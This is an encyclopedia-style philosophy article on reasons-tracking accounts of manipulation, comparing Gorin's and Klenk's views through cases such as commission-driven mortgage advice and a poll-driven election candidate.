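# Reasons-Tracking Accounts of Manipulation

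## What does it mean to say that manipulation fails to track reasons?

A reasons-tracking account of manipulation is a theory of what distinguishes manipulation from other ways of influencing people. For example, two mortgage advisers, Marta and Colin, each see a client who plans to stay in her house for many years and could not afford higher payments. Each adviser tells the client, "Fix your rate for five years. Your payments can't go up, whatever interest rates do." The advice is true and good for these clients. Marta gives it because it suits her client. If the client had been planning to sell next spring, and so to pay a penalty for leaving the deal early, Marta would have told her not to fix. Colin earns a commission on every fixed-rate deal, and he would have said the same thing to a client who was about to sell.

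On a reasons-tracking account, an influence is manipulative when the reasons of the person being influenced do not guide it. So Colin manipulates his client and Marta does not manipulate hers, although both clients hear the same sentences and make the same sensible choice.

The commission by itself does not make the difference. Marta might earn one too, and if she would still have warned off the woman who was selling, her client's reasons still guide her. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes a man called David, whom Dina asks whether she should go to a party. David tells her, truthfully, about guests whom it would be excellent for her to meet, while hoping that she will bring along a friend he is keen on. Cohen judges that David does not manipulate her. A reasons-tracking account can agree, because Cohen stipulates that David is too honest to offer Dina anything but good reasons.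 (Cohen's verdict changes when David seeks Dina out unasked, knowing that she is drawn to him, which suggests that tracking may not be the only thing people respond to in such cases.)

### Supporting reasons and tracking

The influencer is whoever tries to change what another person, the target, does, believes or feels. The outcome is the action, belief, desire or emotion the influencer wants to bring about. In Colin's office, the outcome is a signature on a fixed-rate deal.

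A supporting reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of the outcome for the target. Many things influence people without being supporting reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements report the same fact, so neither supports the operation more than the other. The choice of wording can therefore influence patients without being a supporting reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, makes the same distinction between a motivating reason, which helps to explain what someone did, and a reason that justifies doing it.

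The same consideration can both motivate someone and support their decision, depending on who the target is. "Your payments can't go up" moves Colin's client and also supports her decision. It might also move the woman who is about to sell, but for her the penalty outweighs it. Supporting reasons don't have to concern the target's own interests, since people also have moral reasons to act against their interests.

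That breadth causes some trouble. Philosophers distinguish objective reasons from subjective ones and moral reasons from prudential ones, among others. According to a complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, accounts of this family are hard to assess until someone settles which kind a manipulator fails to respect. Suppose that interest rates are about to collapse and nobody could have known it. The evidence then supports fixing the rate, but the facts do not. Marta can only go by the evidence, so a sensible version of the account can require only that she follow her client's reasons as well as she can make them out.

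To track something is to vary with it because of it. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. A dial with its needle painted on at 20 degrees does not, even though it is correct whenever the room is at 20 degrees. Variation alone is not enough, since two good clocks agree all day without either one following the other. If Colin's bank happened to send him only clients who intended to stay put, his advice would be right every time, but he would still not be tracking his clients' reasons, because those reasons play no part in why he says what he says. An inspector reading his files would see only that his advice always matched what his clients had reason to do, and could not tell him from Marta without finding out what each would have told a different client.

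Tracking someone's reasons does not guarantee good advice, either. If Marta misreads a payslip and gives bad advice, she has made a mistake in following her client's reasons, but she has not ignored them. Moti Gorin, the philosopher whose formulation of the idea is standard, allows for such mistakes with the word "deliberately". In a 2018 chapter on paternalism, he called manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". He came to this view through the claim that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, focuses on the method of influence instead of the outcome, and asks whether the influencer chose that method because it would show the target her reasons. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this the indifference view, having earlier written of carelessness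 and negligence.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Most philosophers start by saying what manipulation is not. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes two people who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, who works for a charity, points out her moral reasons to help people in need. Cody coerces her and Rick tries to persuade her, but neither manipulates her.

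In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares persuaders, coercers and manipulators by the role each intends the target's reasons to play. A persuader wants the target to change because she sees reasons to change. A coercer doesn't aim for this, but he still relies on reasons because he has to create one. A credible threat gives Valerie an excellent reason to hand over her purse, and it works only if she recognizes that reason. A manipulator may use reasons when they are effective and drop them when something else works better. An older view places manipulation halfway along a scale of pressure from persuasion to coercion. Judged instead by how much the influencer relies on reasons, manipulation is further from persuasion than coercion is.

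The comparison also reveals a problem with a bare reasons-tracking account, which would make Cody a manipulator. He would have threatened Valerie whatever reasons she had for keeping her money, so her reasons did not guide him. Gorin avoids this result by stipulating in his full definition that the influence must be non-coercive. Cohen objects that this helps only if one can tell coercion apart from manipulation without already understanding manipulation, and he doubts that anyone can. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, instead accepts that coercion may be a form of manipulation, one that differs from the others by using force and diminishing the target's agency. Robbery is a fairly remote case for a theory about advisers and politicians, and neither answer changes the verdict on Colin.

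In debates about free will, "manipulation" also means wholesale control of a mind, as when neuroscientists control a man through a chip in his brain. Todd remarks that calling those scientists manipulative in the ordinary, pejorative sense would be odd. Gorin and Klenk write about the ordinary sense.

### The rival theories

Philosophers began to publish on the meaning of manipulation only in the 1970s, and Cohen suggests that interest grew after 2000 because of the debate over nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that push people towards one option. Their accounts fall roughly into three families. Many hold that a manipulator bypasses or corrupts the target's reasoning; in one influential variant, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is influence that stays hidden from the target. But nagging and guilt trips are visible, and dressing well for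 a job interview bypasses the interviewer's reasoning without striking most people as manipulative. On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle set out in 1996, a manipulator tries to give the target a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention, such as guilt over something that does not deserve it. This fits Iago's manipulation of Othello well but fits peer pressure poorly, since a teenager who gives in to his friends need not be wrong about anything. The third family starts from cases of pressure like this one. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, imagined a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Most pressure theorists claim only that such pressure is one form of manipulation, which leaves open what it has in common with trickery.

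None of these theories counts Colin as a manipulator. His client thinks his advice over and decides well, so he has neither bypassed nor spoiled her reasoning, and he puts no pressure on her. A trickery theorist could answer that she wrongly believes he has her interests at heart, and a hidden-influence theorist could point to the commission. But a notice on his desk declaring the commission would answer both objections without changing what guides his advice. Readers who think he is still manipulating his client have a reason to look for another theory, and the reasons-tracking account is the obvious candidate. Others will see an ordinary salesman whose product was right for the customer, and will think the account solves a problem they don't have. Much of the argument over the account is about which description of cases like Colin's is better.

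Noggle also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and in the March 2026 revision he puts Gorin and Klenk in different places. He quotes Gorin's definition under the heading of bypassing or undermining reason, next to Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, who think that a manipulator makes the target worse at responding to her reasons. The heading suits Gorin poorly, because Gorin adds later in the quoted sentence that a failure to track reasons need not involve bypassing or subverting the target's rationality at all. Klenk appears later, among the hybrid views, after Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice. Both Baron and Klenk look for the mark of manipulation in the influencer's frame of mind. Noggle also sees some similarity between Klenk's view and trickery, since Klenk's manipulator does not care whether the target changes for a bad reason or for no reason.

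Noggle calls his categories rough and allows that some theories fit more than one. Gorin's and Klenk's theories have more in common than his categories suggest. Both judge whether an influence is manipulative by what guided the influencer, and neither requires any damage to the target's thinking. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that his own current theory, on which manipulators induce mistakes, could be stated in terms of tracking reasons.

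### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

Colin's client lost nothing by taking his advice, but whether he wronged her is a separate question from whether he manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the identification question, about which influences are manipulative, from the evaluation question, about when and why manipulation is immoral. It illustrates the difference with an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would say that he ought to have let the bomb go off. Some philosophers infer that manipulation is always wrong to a degree but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. On a weaker view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and in situations where it lapses, the manipulation is not wrong at all.

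Gorin and Klenk both offer their accounts as answers to the identification question. In a note to his 2014 paper, Gorin considers a doctor who words the options to get a severely depressed patient to choose what the patient, on reflection, thinks best. He holds that the doctor manipulates the patient but that this is not wrong to any degree. For Klenk, an influence either is manipulation or is not, and whether it is wrong depends on the setting. Parents may often manipulate small children, for example, but this becomes harder to defend as the children grow up. Todd instead assumes that a good account should exclude any influence that people rightly regard as innocent. His example is a man who puts on cologne before a date, hoping to be found attractive without giving his date anything to think about.

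This disagreement matters because critics of reasons-tracking accounts often offer harmless cases as counterexamples. A defender can reply that the cologne is a harmless kind of manipulation. The reply is legitimate, since a definition does not have to include a moral verdict. Allen Wood has argued that moral discussion goes better when words like "manipulation" pick out facts that can then serve as grounds for condemning an action. But a defender who gives this reply every time will end up applying the word to much of ordinary social life. Calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism, and a definition that covers cologne, smiles and good manners is far from what people complain about when they use the word. It is fairer to ask whether each case looks like manipulation at all before asking whether anyone should mind.

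We can describe Colin's case in that neutral way by saying that he would have told anyone the same thing. Concluding that he wronged his client requires a further premise, perhaps that people who present themselves as advisers owe their clients some attention to their circumstances. A market trader who calls out the price of his apples also says the same thing to everyone, but he owes passers-by no such attention.

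## Can someone manipulate by giving good reasons and sound arguments?

Colin's client heard something true that counted in favour of fixing her rate, and she fixed it for that reason. If he still manipulated her, then a manipulator need not interfere with the target's thinking. Gorin argued for that conclusion in 2014 against what he took to be the dominant view, that manipulation always either bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. He called this the Bypass or Subvert View and listed seven works that advance some form of it.

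He gives two reasons for the appeal of the view that manipulation always bypasses or damages a person's ability to reason. The first is that it fits a wide range of cases. The second is that people tend to think of manipulation as wrong and of rational persuasion as innocent or even admirable, so they infer that nobody can do both at once. Since rational persuasion engages a person's ability to reason, they conclude that manipulation must get around that ability or damage it.

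Gorin describes the rational capacities in terms he hopes few will dispute. These capacities allow people to revise their beliefs logically, to weigh their options against their beliefs and values, to adjust them when they learn something new, and to act on their judgment about what they have most reason to do. He then takes the strictest reading of the Bypass or Subvert View, finds a case of manipulation that does not fit it, loosens the reading until it covers the case, and looks for another case that does not fit.

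### Election and Futile Treatment

In the strict sense, bypassing someone's rational capacities means influencing her without engaging them at all. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a dean who wants an academic, Beth, to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They implant the attitudes of a driven scholar and remove any values that were holding her back. Beth's own reasoning plays no part in the change.

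In Gorin's case Election, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical that God exists. Suppose some of these voters choose him largely because of the quotations. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated them, yet the plan works only because they can reason. They have to infer that Jones is like them and count this as a reason to vote for him. If Jones had thought they couldn't make that inference, he would not have relied on it.

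"Subvert" seems a better word for what Jones does, since his voters would probably choose differently if they knew more about him. Gorin first takes "subvert" to mean active interference, in which the manipulator produces a state of mind that stops the target's rational capacities from working properly. For example, a man who does not want to see a play triggers his companion's compulsion to check the stove, and she turns back halfway to the theatre. In another example, officials use a compliant press to frighten the public before introducing a bill that will strengthen their hold on power, and the frightened citizens give too much weight to the security the bill promises.

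In Futile Treatment, Dr. Rasmussin uses a bias his patient already has, rather than putting her in a state that hinders her thinking. Ms. Jackson is ninety, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive and scarce treatment for a condition that is not killing her. Dr. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, but he does not want to hurt her by saying why. So he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, instead of telling her that 90% do. She concludes that it is too risky, "refuses" it, and goes on thinking well of him. If he had given her the survival figure, she would have kept demanding the treatment.

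### Lucrative Suicide

Gorin covers Ms. Jackson's case by defining subversion in terms of the function of rational capacities. On the narrow-purpose reading, that function is to help a person achieve her own ends, given her existing beliefs, values and preferences. A manipulator subverts these capacities by changing her behaviour through a process that prevents them from serving this function. Ms. Jackson wants the best chance of a longer life, and the doctor's choice of words led her to act against that aim.

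Gorin's doctor, who words the options to help a severely depressed patient, is already a problem for this reading because his wording helps the patient's capacities work properly. Lucrative Suicide is a harder case. After long reflection, Jacques has decided that life would be meaningless without God and that he would have no reason to live a meaningless life. He believes in God, so he goes on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James doesn't impair Jacques's reasoning or exploit a bias, and the suicide is rational given what Jacques believes and values.

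One can still say that Jacques had no good reason to die, because perhaps he should not have believed that life without God is pointless, or that suicide is the right response to a pointless life. Gorin therefore tries a wide-purpose reading, on which rational capacities exist to guide people towards whatever their reasons really support, whether or not they are aware of those reasons. On this reading, James interferes with that guidance, so the Bypass or Subvert View can count him as a manipulator again.

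### Reasons as causal levers

The wide-purpose reading resembles a theory from Claudia Mills's 1995 essay on manipulation in politics. Mills held that a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. As Gorin notes, James does not quite do this. He never tells Jacques that God's non-existence is a good reason for suicide, since Jacques already thinks so. Gorin repairs the theory by adding that a manipulator may instead exploit a mistake the target is already making.

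Mills also remarked that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". He cares only whether a reason will work, and a bad reason may work as well as a good one or better. Gorin agrees, but points out that a good reason may also work as well as a bad one or better, and someone who cares only about what works will then use the good one. Mills's description of how manipulators choose their reasons therefore conflicts with her claim that they always pass off bad reasons as good ones.

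The metaphor of levers also appears in the trickery account. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictured the manipulator as moving the target's psychological levers away from the settings he himself regards as ideal. Gorin's objection to Mills applies here too, because the manipulator has no reason to move a lever out of its ideal position if that position will get him what he wants.

This argument shows that manipulators will sometimes give good reasons, but not that they are manipulating anyone when they do. A habitual liar tells the truth when it works best, but he is not lying then. Mills could likewise keep her definition by saying that manipulators manipulate only when they use bad reasons. Gorin therefore needs cases in which someone gives only good reasons and still seems to manipulate.

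### Trust Me

He offers two cases. In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman a lie in two months' time, one so egregious that he doubts she will believe it. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice, persuades her with sound arguments, makes true claims that she can easily check, and criticizes others for lying. Shortly before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie.

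Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, and that she could reasonably conclude this if she read his journal a year later. Yet he never bypassed her reasoning, interfered with it or exploited a flaw in it. She even had good reason to trust him, since the only thing that would have counted against it was the lie he planned to tell, and he never told it.

The journal makes the case vivid, but it also confuses matters because it contains a plan to deceive her. Suppose instead that he expects to have to warn her in two months about a dishonest business partner, and he is afraid that she won't believe him. He then does exactly the same things to win her trust. This is much harder to call manipulation, so the verdict seems to depend on what he wants her trust for. A reasons-tracking account can explain the difference, since the man with the warning seeks her trust because she has reason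 to trust him, while the man with the lie would seek it even if she had none. But a trickery theorist can explain it equally well, since only the man with the lie is preparing to deceive her.

Gorin's claim that the man manipulates her even while giving her a sound argument raises a separate difficulty. The man takes great care to give sound arguments and sensible advice, since bad advice would spoil his plan. He therefore bases his advice on her reasons and disregards them only in seeking her trust. Whether he is manipulating her can depend on whether we take the outcome to be her acting on the advice or her trusting him.

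### Global Warming

Gorin's other case involves no planned lie. Candidate Green is running for President only to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she would lose if she made emissions central to her platform. Polling experts tell her which issues voters care about most. She adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she supports it. She argues persuasively for these positions and wins. Then she starts cutting emissions aggressively, which most of her voters oppose.

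Gorin adds that the popular policies may also be the objectively correct ones. In that case, the people who vote for Green because of those policies do what they have good reason to do, and for those reasons. Even so, he says, Green seems to have acted manipulatively by choosing her platform strictly for its popularity, as a means to unpopular policies. He concludes that people can use good reasons and sound arguments manipulatively, and that if manipulation is morally troubling, giving someone good reasons can sometimes be morally troubling too.

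Several details of the story might explain this reaction without Gorin's theory. One is that Green may not believe her own arguments. Mills and Noggle both go by the manipulator's own opinion of the reasons he offers, so if Green privately thinks the arguments for a popular tax cut are bad, their theories already count her as a manipulator, even if the arguments are good. Keith Dowding, a political theorist whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places near theirs, proposes ideal conditions for democratic persuasion that forbid appealing to reasons the persuader does not accept. The case counts against these theories only if Green thinks her arguments are sound, or at least has no view about them.

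In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her pro-choice position on abortion. She sincerely holds this position and gives only accurate, relevant reasons for it, but she withholds some true facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly take them as evidence against it. Breakey argues that Anna manipulates Bob and fails to respect his autonomy, because she has selected the evidence on which he makes up his mind. He does not consider it manipulation to leave something out for lack of time or to avoid a pointless digression.

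Green resembles Anna if she keeps quiet about how aggressively she means to cut emissions. She presumably believes that people ought to elect her, and she knows that many would count her plans as a reason not to. Gorin does not make clear how much she tells them. But Breakey's charge is weaker against politicians, because he thinks audiences expect politicians and salespeople to give only their own side. His theory supports Gorin's claim that people can manipulate with sound arguments, but it does not threaten the Bypass or Subvert View. A defender of that view could reasonably say that Anna subverts Bob's rational capacities by giving him only part of the information he needs.

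To see whether Gorin's case would still involve manipulation, suppose Green thinks her arguments are sound, publishes her emissions plan in full, and intends to keep every promise in her platform. In a similar example from Klenk, a politician who does not care about the environment notices that voters are worried about it, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, but he points out that they have not fallen short of any standard, since it is reasonable to accept good arguments for a true conclusion.

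### Hidden motives

Both politicians still keep their reasons for choosing these arguments to themselves. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Bělohrad (2019) defends Noggle's theory against Gorin by arguing that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. The manipulator, he writes, "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry). On this view, the arguments can be perfectly good, because the faulty belief is the one voters form about Green.

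Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, breaks Bělohrad's position into two premises and rejects both. The first is that all manipulators conceal their true intentions, and the second is that concealing them creates false beliefs and so amounts to deception.

Cohen argues against the claim that manipulation requires concealment by describing manipulators whose targets see what is going on. In one case, a mother objects to a trifle that is none of her business by asking how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees through it and gives in. Bělohrad answers that a target may well see through a manipulator, but the manipulator could not be explicit about her own intentions. Cohen replies with the example of open-label placebos, pills that doctors tell patients are placebos and that, on growing evidence,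 help them anyway. Bělohrad also argues that influence that works in the open is really coercion. Cohen finds this absurd because it would mean that anyone who commits adultery after an open seduction could plead coercion, and that attractive drug company representatives coerce the doctors they charm.

Cohen is convincing about manipulation in general, but these examples do not help Gorin, because the mother does not offer her daughter a good reason and a placebo is not an argument. A trickery theorist can concede that some manipulators are open and still answer Gorin by saying that the man in Trust Me and the candidate in Global Warming manipulate by hiding their motives.

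Cohen's argument against the other premise is more relevant, because it concerns people who do hide their motives. Nicole's neighbour Isaac has had a stroke and feels worthless. She needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she remembers that he is proud of his carpentry and fond of her, so she asks him to make it. He thinks she has come only because she needs help, and doesn't realise that she is trying to help him. Cohen holds that she manipulates Isaac without deceiving him, because she does need a shelf and people don't have to explain their motives to their neighbours. He argues that a general duty to reveal one's intentions would violate people's privacy. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, he thinks that withholding information is deception only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker has promised to reveal it, is professionally obliged to, or is clearly expected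 to.

Whether Green deceives anyone therefore depends on what voters expect of candidates. Some expect candidates to believe in their platforms, and she misleads those voters. Others assume that every platform comes from a pollster, so she does not mislead them. If Gorin's readers would still call her manipulative when her audience included only this second group, deception cannot explain their judgment.

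Klenk has a different objection to the appeal to hidden motives. If the voters' mistake is that they act on a disingenuous influence, he argues, then manipulating people means trying to make them break a rule against falling for manipulation, which makes the definition nearly circular. But Bělohrad does not need that rule, because a false belief about a candidate's motives is faulty simply because it is false, and the trickery account already covers false beliefs. Klenk's stronger objection is that such faults are often only side effects of what the manipulator is trying to do. On Noggle's account, a manipulator *attempts* to give the target a faulty state of mind. The man in Trust Me does attempt this, since his plan depends on the woman believing he is honest. Green needs voters to believe that her policies are good and that she will carry them out, and both beliefs are true. She gains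 nothing if they also believe she loves the policies, unless they would stop supporting her otherwise.

### The candidate who explains herself

Now suppose Green tells the voters everything. She opens each rally by saying that she is running to cut emissions, that she took the rest of her platform from the polls, and that she would have chosen other policies if the polls had been different. Then she gives the same sound arguments as before and promises to carry out the policies.

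The accusation is now much weaker. Voters can no longer treat her support as evidence that a policy is good, but they can still judge her arguments, which are no worse because she is the one making them. They know what they are getting, including the emissions cuts, and can decide whether it is a fair exchange. She is now something like a barrister, who argues for whichever side hires her. Jurors know this, and few people would call a barrister manipulative merely for presenting a sound case that she did not choose on its merits.

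Yet her candour doesn't change how she chose her platform. She is no more guided by the voters' reasons than the secretive candidate is, so a reasons-tracking account should imply that either both manipulate or neither does. Anyone who thinks that only the secretive Green manipulates must believe that concealment matters at least as much as tracking.

A defender of the account could insist that the open Green is a manipulator too. Gorin does think that some manipulators act openly. In a companion chapter from the same year, which Klenk quotes, he describes a man who wants a promotion and tries to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, start drinking again. The man drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, "all the while making no secret of his intentions", until she relapses. He is clearly manipulating her, but he exploits a weakness that his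 openness does not remove. Voters who hear a sound argument from a candid politician have no comparable weakness for her to exploit, so the example gives little reason to call Green a manipulator.

Another reply is that Green does follow the voters' reasons to some extent, because people's wants give them some of their reasons, and polls measure what people want. That may be a fair description of democratic politics, but it applies equally to the secretive Green, who read the same polls. Neither candidate would then be manipulating the voters, and Gorin would lose his example. A defender might also say that the open Green shows respect for the voters' reasons by telling them something that could count against her. That depends on why she tells them. If her pollsters have found that candour is popular, she is candid for the same reason she supports the tax cut, which is that voters like it.

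Colin's case differs from Green's in that his client takes his recommendation as a judgment about her circumstances. If he told her that he would say the same thing to anyone, she would have no reason to rely on it, and he would probably lose the sale. He fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, since he can only succeed with people who do not understand what he is doing. Whether Green would pass depends on how voters would take her speech, and Gorin specifies only that she would lose if she made emissions her central plank.

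Gorin's case against the Bypass or Subvert View does not depend on whether Green manipulates voters by hiding her motives or by failing to track reasons. Voters who do not know why she chose her platform still weigh good arguments and act on them, and their ignorance does not turn them away from what their reasons support. If she manipulates them by hiding her motives, she does so without subverting their rational capacities on any of the readings Gorin considers. Bělohrad's explanation of the case therefore counts against the view as much as Gorin's own does. But rejecting the view does not commit anyone to Gorin's definition of manipulation as a failure to track reasons. Global Warming supports that definition only if readers would still find Green manipulative when she is open about her motives. Gorin never describes that version of the case, and in the original he appeals only to how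 her conduct seems.

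## What exactly must the influencer be guided by?

An adviser chooses what to recommend to a client and how to get the client to accept it. Marta bases both choices on her client's reasons. She recommends fixing the rate because it suits the client, and she explains about the payments because the explanation shows the client why it does. Other advisers might base only one of the choices on the client's reasons. Suppose that Nora recommends whatever suits each client but gets them to sign by flattering them about how good they are with numbers. Piotr earns a commission and wants every client to fix, whatever their plans, but on principle he uses only a full and honest comparison of the deals to persuade them.

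Gorin's formula, on which manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons, does not settle whether Piotr or Nora is a manipulator. On the outcome version of the account, the target's reasons must guide what the influencer is trying to bring about, so Piotr manipulates his clients and Nora does not. On the means version, the influencer must choose a method because it reveals reasons to the target, which reverses both verdicts. Colin fails both tests, since he would recommend the same deal to anyone and uses his sentence about payments because it sells.

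### The outcome version and the means version

Klenk understands Gorin's proposal as the outcome version, on which people manipulate whenever they try to change someone while neglecting whether the change is reasonable for that person. Gorin might not accept this as the whole of his view. His formula mentions a process of influence, and a process can fail to track reasons even when it has a reasonable result. The outcome version is one precise reading of his formula, but it conflicts with some of his own verdicts. Gorin thinks that the doctor who words a depressed patient's options to match her own considered judgment manipulates her. He also criticizes Noggle for overlooking paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator believes that good reasons support what he gets the target to do.

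In Klenk's definition of the means version, an influencer manipulates when he aims for the target to do, think or feel something by some method and disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. For example, a car salesman manipulates a customer if he doesn't care whether his patter would show her any reasons she has to buy the car. Klenk warns that indifference to whether she has such reasons does not alone make him a manipulator. The salesman need not be conscious of his aim or his disregard.

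Klenk's real-life examples of people like Nora are parents and nudge designers. They may care a good deal whether a child or customer has reason to do what they want, but they choose whichever method is most likely to work. Parents do this partly because small children don't yet grasp reasons well.

Klenk also compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Bullshitters can say true things when the truth happens to serve them, and Colin gives his client a good reason in roughly the same way.

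### What it takes to reveal a reason

On Klenk's definition, a method reveals reasons if it helps the target to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognizes those reasons. A method does not qualify if it gets her to do the right thing without recognizing those reasons, or for the wrong kind of reason. By "helps" he means that the method makes her more likely to respond to her reasons. He allows that an influencer can do this with words, a picture, an insinuation or a display of emotion.

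Emotion belongs on the list because people often notice reasons by feeling something. Drivers know that texting at the wheel is dangerous, but a film of a crash may lead them to give the danger the weight it deserves for the first time, even if it tells them nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises graphic warnings of this sort as a problem for equating manipulation with non-rational influence, since they do not look obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information. Klenk can say that a road safety officer who chooses the film because it makes the danger vivid is revealing a reason, while a fundraiser who chooses it because shaken people donate more is not.

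Klenk thus disagrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk replies that many influences don't try to engage reflection and are innocent, because people often have good reason to think, feel and act without reflecting. For example, someone who shouts "Look out!" at a pedestrian doesn't want the pedestrian to deliberate.

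If a method must make the target more likely to respond to her reasons, Klenk still needs to specify what the method should be compared with. A photograph of a diseased lung may work better on a smoker than saying nothing and worse than talking to him for ten minutes. Compared with silence, even Nora's flattery might qualify if it keeps a client in the room long enough to read the terms. Klenk acknowledged in 2024 that the ideal of revealing reasons needs to be specified in more detail.

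The other difficulty concerns one-sided influence. Klenk's definition of manipulation mentions only reasons for the outcome the influencer wants. But he explains "revealing" in terms of what the target's reasons support, which must also depend on the reasons against that outcome. Suppose a salesman hands out a leaflet that lists a product's genuine advantages and omits its drawbacks, and he does so because it shows customers their reasons to buy. He meets the definition's demand, but he has not helped a customer for whom the drawbacks are decisive. Breakey's example of Anna, who withheld facts that might have turned Bob against her view of abortion, raises the same difficulty. Klenk could require influencers to reveal the reasons on both sides, but barristers and campaigners would then struggle to avoid manipulating people.

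### Klenk's arguments against the outcome version

Klenk argues that adding a requirement about outcomes would not improve his account. He judges that someone who cares about the process but not the outcome does not seem manipulative, while someone who cares about the outcome but not the process does. His argument therefore relies on how people would react to Piotr and Nora.

He is probably right about Nora. Her clients got good deals, but it is natural to say she manipulated them into signing, and Gorin's verdict on the doctor suggests he would agree. Piotr also seems innocent, and his method explains why. A client who is about to sell her house reads his comparison, sees the penalty for leaving early, and declines. Her reasons do not affect what Piotr wants, but he has chosen a method that lets them control what happens.

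The answer is less clear when an honest process has a terrible result. In Gorin's Lucrative Suicide case, James argues his cousin Jacques out of his belief in God so that Jacques will kill himself and leave him money. Suppose James were scrupulous, using only arguments he thinks are sound and dropping any that Jacques can answer. He would care how Jacques changes his mind about God but not whether Jacques has any reason to die, and many readers will still think he manipulates Jacques.

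Klenk can reach that verdict too, because James wants his cousin Jacques to die, and an argument about God reveals no reason for Jacques to die if he has none. But this reply brings the two versions closer together. Nobody can reveal a reason that does not exist, so an influencer who chooses a method because it reveals supporting reasons must pay some attention to whether there are any. Klenk writes of reasons that may exist, so Piotr can leave that question to his clients, but only because the comparison would also show them if they had no reason to sign.

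Klenk's other argument is that the outcome version would count all influence as manipulation unless it is altruistic or mutually beneficial. His example is a marketer who puts up a poster outlining the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer need not care about the ends of everyone who sees it, and Klenk thinks he does not manipulate them. He adds that people may want others to do something simply because they themselves would benefit, as long as they try to bring it about by showing the others reasons to do it.

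The charge about altruism is too strong, because an influencer can follow people's reasons without caring about them. Marta might warn off the woman who was selling, and do so only because a regulator audits Marta's files. Her motive would be selfish, but her client's reasons would still guide her advice.

The poster is a better objection, but its force depends on what the marketer wants. If he wants the medicine to reach people it would help, their reasons guide him in a general way. He knows nothing about any particular passer-by, but he would not advertise a medicine that did nothing. If he wants everyone to buy it, ill or well, the outcome version implies that he manipulates people. Klenk's objection is then convincing, since a healthy passer-by who reads an accurate list of benefits can see that the medicine is not for her.

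However, the poster also causes trouble for the means version. Marketers usually choose a poster because they expect it to sell. If this marketer did, and would happily have used a picture of a smiling family instead, then he did not choose the list of benefits because it reveals reasons, and on the means version he manipulates everyone who reads it. Klenk grants that very many economic interactions will count as manipulative because sellers do not aim to reveal buyers' reasons, but he thinks this is tolerable because manipulation need not be objectionable. A defender of the outcome version can say the same about the marketer. The example favours Klenk only if the marketer chose the poster in order to inform people, and Klenk never tells us why the marketer chose it.

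### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk has changed both his terms and part of his theory since 2020. He first called manipulation careless influence, and his 2021 article is subtitled "Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless". In the manuscript *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he also calls it negligent influence, using "negligence" as a term of art. Marcia Baron described a similar frame of mind in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do what he wants and recklessness about how he gets it.

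By 2024, Klenk had replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators, when many manipulators plan cleverly and carefully. Someone who agonizes over which method to use can still be manipulating if revealing reasons to the target does not play a decisive part in the choice.

A different drawback of "negligence" was that, in ordinary and legal use, it implies a breach of a duty of care. The manuscript does describe manipulators as violating a norm of care that governs how people influence one another. In the 2024 statement, Klenk instead describes manipulation as a departure from the ideal of persuasion. This suits his view that much manipulation is permissible, because one can depart from an ideal without breaching a duty.

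The definition also changed. In 2021, a manipulator was someone who *disregarded* whether his method revealed reasons. In 2024, an influence is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons does not *explain* the choice of method. Suppose a charity worker tests two leaflets and uses the one that raises more money. She later reads it and is pleased to find it informative. She has not disregarded whether the leaflet reveals reasons, so she arguably isn't a manipulator under the earlier definition. But she is one under the later definition, because she chose the leaflet for the money it raised.

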